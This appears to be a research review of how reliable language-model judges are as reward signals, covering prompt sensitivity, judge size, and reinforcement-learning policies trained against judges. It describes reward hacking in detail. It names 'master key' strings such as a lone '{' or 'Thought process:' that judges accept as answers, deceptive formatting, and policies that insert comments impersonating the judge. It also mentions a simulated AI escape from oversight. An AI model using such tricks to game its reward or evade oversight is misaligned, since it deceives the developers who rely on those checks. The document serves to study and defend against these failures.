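Strict and lenient prompts ask for different things, but a judge may also change its verdict between two prompts that mean the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with a benchmark of 880 items and 25 judges. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true (250 items), rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), choose the passage more relevant to a query (250), or choose the better of two responses (130).

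Each item comes with two instructions that differ only in wording. One pair for the true-or-false task reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both instructions.

A judge can also contradict itself when it receives exactly the same prompt twice, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each prompt a second time, unchanged, and subtracted:

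effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts

If a judge gives the same verdict on 99% of items when the prompt is repeated exactly and on 90% when it is reworded, rewording reduces agreement by 9 percentage points. This figure doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are correct, so a judge that gets every item wrong in the same way each time gets a perfect score.

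Rewording the prompt reduced judges' agreement with themselves by an average of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on truth, 4.5 on the choice between responses and 3.4 on relevance. These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of repeated prompts, because such judges have little agreement left to lose and so can look misleadingly stable. Models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and truth clearly exceeded the 2 points that Bellibatlu and colleagues had set as the smallest meaningful loss.

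The table shows the percentage of matching verdicts for some of the judges.

| Judge | Truth, identical prompt | Truth, reworded | Coherence, identical prompt | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.8 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0 | 88.8 | 78.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 70.4 |
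| Gemma-4-31B | 99.2 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 73.6 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that parameter count does not predict stability within a model family. Rewording the prompt lowered the consistency of the three Qwen3 judges, in order of size, by 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on truth and by 16.8, 20.4 and 27.2 points on coherence. The larger judges still gave the same verdict more often under both wordings, because they contradicted themselves less even before the rewording. Someone choosing among these three would therefore get steadier verdicts from the largest, but should not expect it to be less sensitive to the prompt. The smallest judges with a stated size had 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about judges with 1 or 2 billion.

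Judges seem particularly unstable when they rate on a scale. Coherence, the only task with a five-point scale, had the largest loss for 14 of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. The scale does not fully explain this, since coherence remained the least stable task after Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories. Coherence may also be harder to define than truth.

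The benchmark depends on the two instructions in each pair asking for the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both allowed the same answers and that neither asked the reverse question, but no independent person or model compared the meanings. They had withdrawn an earlier version because one instruction swapped the meaning of the two answers, which made every judge look inconsistent. Someone comparing versions of their own prompt could easily make the same mistake. The benchmark also can't identify the best wording, because it used different instructions for different items.

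*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) instead attributes most reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring methods, such as exact answer matching, and finds that using a language model as the judge gives more consistent results. But it varied the prompts given to the models being tested, while Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the judge's prompt. Their judges also chose from a few fixed labels, which leaves little room for scoring to create prompt sensitivity.

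A policy can't directly exploit a judge's sensitivity to how its instructions are worded, since the policy can't change them. The sensitivity still matters for reward hacking because an error rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another, even if the two prompts look equivalent.

### Changes in the answer's layout

The policy controls how its answer looks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, 2026) tested four then state-of-the-art judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and AI agent behaviour. Simple formatting changes to a response made the judges less consistent, as did paraphrasing it or changing its length. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks.

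According to *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes the software behind these tests, a judge's score should stay the same after an edit that preserves the meaning and change after an edit that alters it. A judge can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a judge that accepts everything meets the first but fails the second, so it is useless.

Dev and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and they trained no policy against the judges. Their results are a reason to test layout, but they don't measure how much harm it does. Harm is plausible because a policy can learn any layout that makes judges more likely to accept wrong answers, and Simonds and colleagues found that deceptive formatting was among the tricks that worked on small judges.

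### Prompts that fit only their test cases

Developers usually improve a judge's prompt by trying it on labelled examples and revising it where the judge goes wrong. Wahi did this with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code repositories used for tuning, the judge gave exactly the same rating as the human experts 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, exact agreement with the same prompt was only 51.9%.

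The judge agreed on 12 of the 15 repositories and 28 of the 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, it agreed on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The natural explanation is that the prompt had overfitted to peculiarities of the 15 examples. Some of the drop may instead reflect disagreement between human experts and the language model that labelled the other repositories. Senior engineers had rated only the 15, and the model had been adjusted to match their ratings.

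The sample was also too small to support the first figure. Even if the prompt had not been tuned on these 15 cases, 12 agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate between about 52% and 96%.

Adding rules to the prompt did not improve agreement on the full set. Wahi first tightened the rating definitions to make the judge less lenient, then capped the ratings of code with certain known defects, and also tried telling the judge to verify its reasoning step by step. Agreement started at 25 repositories and stayed between 23 and 25 through four rounds of these changes. It rose to 28 only when Wahi made the judge write its explanation before the rating, without changing the rules.

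This seems to contradict the Countdown experiment, where only the most explicit prompt succeeded. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In Countdown, a prompt can tell the judge exactly what to check, because an expression either equals the target or does not. Longer instructions don't make the difficult part of grading a program easier, because no list of rules settles whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

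Revising the prompt automatically is also risky. In an early version of Wahi's system, a second model rewrote the judge's prompt and replaced all the rating rules with a placeholder. The judge then responded in ordinary prose without ratings, which the software couldn't read, so it silently recorded every rating as a 3. Because most human ratings were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore selected the placeholder prompt as the best one, and only a human check uncovered the mistake.

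A similar default in a training run could be worse. If the software accepts an answer whenever it can't read the judge's verdict, a policy could earn rewards by writing answers that confuse the judge. Unreadable verdicts are common enough for this to matter. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose between two responses, 11% of its outputs were malformed.

### A procedure for writing and checking a prompt

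1. Set aside some labelled answers before writing the prompt, and do not look at the judge's verdicts on them until the prompt is finished. Wahi's 15 repositories were too few. With 100 answers, a measured agreement of 80% still has a margin of error of about 8 points in each direction.

2. Let a program extract the final answer, and reject the answer if there is nothing to extract. This stops a master key that comes without a marked answer, which Omni-Judge's instructions failed to do.

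3. If the judge has a reference answer, try the prompt without the question. This worked well for Zhao and colleagues on mathematics, but check that the judge still accepts correct answers in different forms.

4. State each condition that a correct answer has to meet and ask for a yes-or-no verdict. The Countdown results favour explicit conditions where the task has them, and the coherence results are a reason to avoid rating scales where a simple verdict will do.

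5. Run a strict and a lenient version on the same labelled answers, and compare both the true-positive rate and the FPR. As the Llama judge showed, a low FPR can simply mean that the judge rejects almost everything.

6. Repeat the test with an identical prompt, with a reworded one, and with the same answers in a different layout. If the last two change many more verdicts than the first, the measured error rates depend on details that should not matter.

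7. Count unreadable verdicts separately and give them no reward, so that a broken prompt can't pass for a good one.

8. Measure the FPR again on the policy's new answers as training proceeds. All four Countdown prompts would have passed a test at the start.

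## Judge size and agreement with the truth on fixed answers

A fixed test set measures how well a judge grades when no policy is training against it. Larger judges generally do better on such tests, but most of the improvement comes at the small end of the size range, and greater size does not reliably make a judge reject master keys.

### Agreement with human graders

Zhao and colleagues compared seven Qwen2.5 models as judges, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (0.5B to 72B). Qwen2.5-7B answered 2,500 questions, 500 from each of the five benchmarks in the master-key test, and each judge compared its answers with the reference answers. Five of the researchers also graded 500 of the answers, using search engines but not language models, and a majority vote decided each label.

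They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each accept half of the answers, they agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. If each accepts 90% of the answers, they agree on 82% by chance, and agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

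The table also gives accuracy on VerifyBench, a public set of answers with references and human labels, and on its harder version.

| Judge | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.10 | 55.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.83 | 84.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.82 | 88.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 92.4 | 78.4 |
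| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.88 | 93.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3 | 78.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.73 | 80.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 92.5 | 77.1 |

The 0.5B judge agreed with the human graders barely more often than chance, and on VerifyBench-Hard it did worse than a coin toss. Kappa was 0.83 at 1.5B, no higher at 3B or 7B, and 0.88 from 14B upwards. Each kappa is based on 500 answers and has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

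Accuracy on VerifyBench rose with each increase in judge size, but only by about 5 percentage points between 7B and 72B. On the harder version, accuracy did not improve consistently beyond 7B. Model family also mattered, since Llama3-70B agreed with the human graders about as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B did.

All these judges had a reference answer, so the good results at 1.5B don't show that such a small model could judge without one.

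### What a larger judge does better

Huang and colleagues compared 1.5B and 7B judges on harder material. They took a 32B reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems and kept only those that a rule-based program did not accept. GPT-4o labeled about one in six of these answers correct. In a separate check, it agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.93.

The results are given as precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the true-positive rate. R1-Distill-Qwen is a series of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

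| Series | Precision, 1.5B | Precision, 7B | Recall, 1.5B | Recall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Precision rose in all three series, while recall clearly improved only in the last. For the general Qwen2.5 judges, the figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 5% to about 2%, but the larger judge still rejected about half of the correct answers that the program had missed.

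This difference almost disappears if the test also includes the answers that the program accepted. On MATH problems, the 1.5B judge then had a precision of 0.993 and a recall of 0.956, compared with 0.997 and 0.954 for the 7B judge. Most answers are easy to compare with a reference, so a test on typical answers can make a 1.5B judge look as good as one several times its size.

### Judges from 2026

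Recent models score near the maximum on this task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The judges saw the question, an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reference answer. Each judge graded every answer with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,600 verdicts.

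Accuracy ranged from 94.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 97.9% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B reached 97.1%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 97.0%. A current 27B model can therefore compare answers with references about as accurately as a leading commercial model.

These figures are somewhat too high because most of the labels came from the judges' own verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the truth if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on it. This settled 553 of the 600 cases, and any mistake that nearly all the judges shared counted as correct. They resolved the other 47 cases by hand. Average accuracy on those was only 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss-120b.

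Judges tend to go wrong on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the combined verdict of nine frontier judges is worth about as much as that of two independent judges.

The same problem weakens an encouraging result for small judges in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists. A Qwen3.5 judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with other judges about as closely as the 27B version did, with a rank correlation of 0.972 and an average score difference of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. *ListQA* concludes that 4B models can serve as reliable judges for this benchmark. That is reasonable if the goal is to get the same scores from a cheaper judge, but agreement between judges does not show that either is right.

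Some recent models are too small for some kinds of judging. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses on various attributes. The 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5 chose the second response about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped the order, so they were mostly reacting to position. But Qwen2.5-1.5B did well at matching answers to references, so the smallest usable size evidently depends on the task.

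### Master keys follow a different curve

If resistance to master keys came with accuracy, the FPR on them would fall steadily as judges grew. Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran their ten strings through the whole Qwen2.5 series:

| Size | FPR on master keys | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | lowest of all | almost none |
| 1.5B–3B | rises sharply | good |
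| 7B–14B | low again | good to very good |
| 32B–72B | climbs again | very good |

The average false positive rate was 12.6% for the 7B judge and 66.8% for the 72B judge, although the 72B judge agreed better with the human graders. The 0.5B judge's low rate does not show that it is a good judge, because a judge that rejects nearly everything also rejects master keys. Zhao and colleagues report that the pattern held across all five benchmarks and all ten strings.

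They offer a separate explanation for each range of sizes:

- The 0.5B judge compares the texts literally and rejects whatever looks different from the reference.
- The 1.5B and 3B judges recognise loose similarities, such as a shared unit or a synonym, but can't check the details, so they accept too much.
- The 7B and 14B judges can compare precisely and are still cautious.
- The 32B and 72B judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer.

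Zhao and colleagues present this as a preliminary hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They tested only the last part, by leaving the question out of the prompt, and the results only partly supported it. The change also lowered the false positive rate of the 7B judge, which, according to the hypothesis, does not solve the questions.

There are two further objections, based on their detailed results. First, on the AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time, a blank space 17.9% and the Japanese word for "solution" 12.9%, whereas a judge that ignores the policy's answer should accept every string about equally often. Second, the model had to reply YES or NO at once, and it seems unlikely to have solved nine in ten contest problems without writing anything down.

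The size ranges don't fit the Llama judges either. Llama3-8B is about as large as the supposedly well-calibrated Qwen2.5-7B but accepted nearly as many master keys as Llama3-70B. Self-solving may explain some of the false positives, but there must be other causes. The explanations for the smaller judges haven't been tested.

### A second test without the rise at the top

Huang and colleagues tested judges of up to 72B parameters on 13 families of deceptive text. The table gives the average percentage of these strings that each judge accepted.

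| Size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.2 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| 7B | 3.7 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| 14B | 2.2 | not tested | 1.6 |
| 32B | 2.6 | not tested | 1.8 |
| 72B | 1.2 | 12.0 | not tested |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger judges were mostly safer, and Qwen2.5-72B was the safest general model in its series instead of the worst. The two studies used different strings, but the prompt may matter more. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for judges without special training leaves out the question. When Zhao and colleagues also left it out, their 72B judge accepted no more master keys than their 7B judge on any of the three mathematics benchmarks, but it still accepted far more on the other two benchmarks. The rise in accepted master keys at the largest judge sizes therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the subject, and it does not hold for large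 judges in general.

The falling averages also have exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the claims with a sham explanation, while the 14B and 72B versions accepted none. Testing only those two sizes would have given no reason to expect this weakness at 32B.

### The audits of Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues published their audit of Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 with 14 known strings. They gave the judges Huang and colleagues' prompt without the question. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not hold with it switched on. Qwen2.5-7B judged the same strings with the same prompt.

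| Judge | "{" accepted (%) | "Thought process:" accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 1.5 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's weakness is almost entirely that it accepted the single character "{" as an answer. It never saw the questions, so solving them can't be why it accepted "{".

The audit shows that a current open model of moderate size can reject nearly all the known strings without special training as a verifier. It doesn't show what made the difference, because the two newer models come from different releases and their sizes are hard to compare. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more parameters in total, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion for each token, which is fewer than the other model uses.

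### Why one accuracy figure cannot rank judges

When a judge's verdict is used as a reward, wrongly accepting an answer is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, but accuracy counts both errors equally. The table splits the errors of five of the judges Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested into these two types, calculated from their error counts and the share of errors that were false acceptances.

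| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9 | 32 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3 | 105 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6 | 65 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1 | 208 | 6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 are equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Terra is less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 but accepted far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejected a correct answer, perhaps partly because another Google model had written the answers.

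The share of errors that are false acceptances can also mislead, because it falls when a judge rejects more correct answers, even if it accepts just as many wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 22 wrong answers with both the shortest and the longest prompt, but the number of correct answers it rejected rose from 9 to 56. The share therefore fell from 71% to 28%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers in the test. On VerifyBench-Hard, a rule-based program and Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same accuracy, at 76.0% and 75.2%. But on macro F1, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, the program scored 60.2% and Qwen2.5-3B 72.6%. The choice of test can change a judge's score even more. General-Verifier's accuracy was 50.2% on VerifyBench-Hard but 98.8% when Lyu and colleagues tested it on their policy's ordinary answers, half of them correct and half wrong.

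Ordinary answers also contain almost none of the text that fools a judge. If one answer in 1,000 were a lone "{", a judge that always accepted it would lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In Lyu and colleagues' test on ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.7% and xVerify-0.5B scored 98.5%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on most of the audit problems, while xVerify accepted each string on at most 0.4% of them.

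Accuracy is useful for ruling judges out, since no prompt or filter will make a judge like Qwen2.5-0.5B worth training against. For the remaining judges, a developer should compare the two kinds of error separately. Developers should also test judges of any size on known exploits, because models of neighbouring sizes in the same series sometimes differ sharply on the same exploit string.

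## Judge size when a policy trains against the judge

The best evidence that a stronger judge stays reliable when a policy trains against it comes from an integration experiment by Simonds and colleagues. They trained a 7B Qwen model, which had learned to reason from a DeepSeek model's outputs, on variants of problems from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in calculating integrals. GPT-4o graded the solutions without a reference answer. The policy's score on the exam problems rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored 42%. A judge can grade integrals better than it solves them because an integral is hard to find but easy to check by differentiating it.

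Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o was less sensitive to the prompt than the Qwen judges and that its verdicts stayed in line with mathematical correctness. But they give no false-positive rate for GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. The exam has only 20 problems, so the improvement amounts to three or four more correct answers.

The task may also explain part of the success, because a small judge worked on integrals too. On a set of simpler integrals, Qwen2.5-7B graded its own answers with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10%. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept improving on the test problems. When the same model wrote, solved and graded its own practice problems, it reached 43% on the exam, an 8% improvement. Neither run collapsed as the runs with three of the four Countdown prompts had. Simonds and colleagues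 leave open whether policies get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting the exploits.

### Twelve policy–judge pairs

Isolating the effect of the judge requires training the same policy against several judges. Wang did this with two Qwen2.5 policies (0.5B and 1.5B) and eight judges ranging from 0.6B to 8B, covering 12 of the 16 possible pairs with two to four training runs each. The policies trained on GSM8K, and the judges scored each solution without seeing a reference answer or writing out any reasoning.

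Every judge accepted some wrong answers before training began. Wang therefore measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy went on to use:

fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR before training) ÷ (1 − FPR before training)

A fooled fraction of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's FPR rose from 0.16 to 0.47 against the 0.5B policy, so its fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or 0.37. The onset is the training step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

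The onset threshold in the table is 0.3. The last column shows the policy's accuracy on 200 held-out problems after 150 training steps. The 0.5B policy started at 33% and the 1.5B policy at 61%.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Onset (step) | Plateau | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.975 | 9 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.816 | 25 |
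| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.374 | 33 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.834 | 11 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.673 | 30 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.989 | 2 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.853 | 21 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.980 | 47 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.965 | 43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.654 | 59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.414 | 61 |
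| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.802 | 44 |

Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. With the 0.5B policy, going from the 1.5B to the 3B Qwen judge lowered the plateau by 0.16, and going from 3B to 7B lowered it by another 0.44. Exploitation took about 49 steps with the 7B judge, compared with 14 with the smallest. The difference between sizes was 0.16 for the Llama judges and 0.14 for the OLMo judges, and the OLMo difference was barely distinguishable from zero. In both of these families, the two sizes came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

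Across model families, size was a poor predictor of how easily a judge could be exploited. The plateaus of the 7B and 8B judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, and OLMo-2-7B did no better than Qwen2.5-3B. It is reasonable to expect a larger model from the same series to be harder to exploit, but not a larger model from another developer.

The trend within families had already appeared in 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policies over-optimised larger reward models less. They also found that a 6B policy over-optimised about as much as a 1.2B policy.

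### Less exploitation without more learning

Even the most robust judge in Wang's experiment did not detectably improve the policy. The largest average gain in any pair, at any point in training, was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. Accuracy ended where it had started under Qwen2.5-7B and fell under weaker judges, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. The judges accepted a growing share of answers during training. Qwen2.5-3B accepted 57% of the 0.5B policy's answers to the held-out problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

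To check whether the policies could learn anything from such a short run, Wang repeated the training with gold labels as the reward. The accuracy of the 1.5B policy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its flat accuracy under Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be weak evidence against that judge, but its collapse under the weakest judges is clear evidence against them.

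A developer who looked only at the answers sampled during training would have thought the policy was improving, because their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Those answers are generated partly at random, whereas Wang tested the policy on its most likely answer. After 50 steps against Qwen2.5-3B, the 1.5B policy's random samples were correct 23 points more often, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, again within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers that were already most likely, which isn't much of an improvement. The same happened early in the runs with gold labels, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

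At step 57 of its training against Qwen2.5-7B, the 1.5B policy gave 31 instead of 41 in the problem about Randy's pictures. The judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1. Most accepted mistakes were ordinary errors like this one. Of 220 accepted answers that a program had marked as wrong, 127 followed a wrong plan, for example by leaving out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread the problem.

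Such slips were about as common with the 7B Qwen judge as with the smaller ones. Of the 40 answers examined for each judge, they made up 10 for the 1.5B judge, 12 for the 3B judge and 9 for the 7B judge. The 7B judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but a policy did not need to make subtler mistakes to get past it.

### The judge's own ability or its lead over the policy

Larger judges might resist exploitation because they are better at recognising wrong answers, regardless of which model wrote them. Alternatively, resistance might depend on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. If it depends mainly on the judge's own ability, a judge that worked with one policy should be reusable with a somewhat stronger one, whereas if it depends on the gap, the judge has to improve whenever the policy does.

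In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on contest mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, without reference answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

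Unlike Wang's policies, this one learned a good deal at first. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on gold labels, and then declined while its reward kept rising. Among other tricks, it learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments, and by the 60% mark nearly all did. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

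Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited it faster. This result fits both the gap explanation and the other one. The policy was the same in both runs, so weakening the judge reduced its ability and widened the gap at the same time.

Their remedy adds some support for the gap explanation. A second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge decided, which gave the judge help from a model as strong as the one it was grading. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. With the weakened judge, a critique followed by a rebuttal from the policy brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. Help from a stronger model can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, but the critiques need a length cap.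 Without one, the critic learned to win almost every exchange through long-winded criticism.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the gap into a formula. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge an opponent, and gave each model one Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

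1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The overseer's chance of winning is one half when the ratings are equal and 1 in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted weaker models supervised stronger ones, in several steps if necessary. When the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debates but 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control.

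In this framework, the gap in general ability determines the outcome only when both roles benefit equally from general ability. In debates about factual questions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, so the outcome depended only on the judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. None of the games involved training against an overseer, so they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

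Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the explanations against each other. In each, the judge-policy combination with the larger gap has the weaker judge. The gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, both measured before training.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Gap | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
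| A | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was exploited sooner and ended up accepting more wrong answers. If the size of that lead determined how soon a judge was exploited, this judge would have lasted at least as long as the other. At an onset threshold of 0.5, which Wang originally specified, the 3B judge in comparison A was exploited 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge.

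The policy's size did not affect how much it fooled Qwen2.5-7B. The two plateaus were 0.37 and 0.41, but a labelling error accounts for the difference. The answer-extraction program took the last number in each final answer, so it extracted 2 from "240 oysters in 2 hours" and marked a correct answer as wrong. With such cases corrected, both plateaus were about 0.37.

These results suggest that the judge's own ability predicts the plateau better than the gap does, but 12 pairs are too few to be conclusive. Across the pairs, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. The difference between these correlations has a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so it could be negligible. There were only two policies, and the gap is the judge's score minus a constant for each policy, so the two measures largely rise and fall together. The pairs also reuse the same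 few judges and policies, so even that wide interval is too narrow.

Wang hardly tested the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy's 61%. The policy fooled it about as quickly as it fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both plateaus were close to 1, so a wider gap in capability could hardly have raised them.

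AUC doesn't fully capture a judge's robustness either. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with an AUC of 0.70 on the 1.5B policy's answers. With Qwen3-0.6B, the policy took 18 steps to reach the onset and the plateau was 0.98, compared with 34 steps and 0.80 with Llama-3.2-3B.

### Larger judges on open-ended tasks

Essays, stories and medical advice have no final answer to compare with a gold label, so experiments on these tasks measure quality with one or more stronger models. A policy that appears to improve may only have learned to produce what those models score highly.

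In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of judges for creative writing. They trained a 32B model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used its labels to train Qwen3 judges of 0.6B to 14B. They then trained policies of 0.6B to 8B on the judges' choices between pairs of new stories, and used the 32B model to rate the results on an Elo scale.

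Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger ones led a 4B policy to write better-rated stories, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The effect of size was less consistent for judges that reasoned first. The benefit of a judge larger than the policy could come from its size or from its lead over the policy, since enlarging the judge increases both.

Comparing judges of the same size is more informative. The policy's rating peaked at 476 with an untrained 4B judge that gave only verdicts, and at 961 with a 4B judge trained on the 32B model's labels. The judge's training therefore mattered a great deal, independently of its size. But higher accuracy on fixed examples did not guarantee a better reward. Some intermediate versions of a 4B reasoning judge trained better policies than later, more accurate versions did. All these ratings reflect the preferences of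 one 32B model, and a limited check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

Using a larger judge does not eliminate reward hacking at this scale. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still observed severe reward hacking with a 14B non-reasoning judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Zhou concludes that enlarging a reference-free judge is not enough to make it trustworthy when answers are hard to check.

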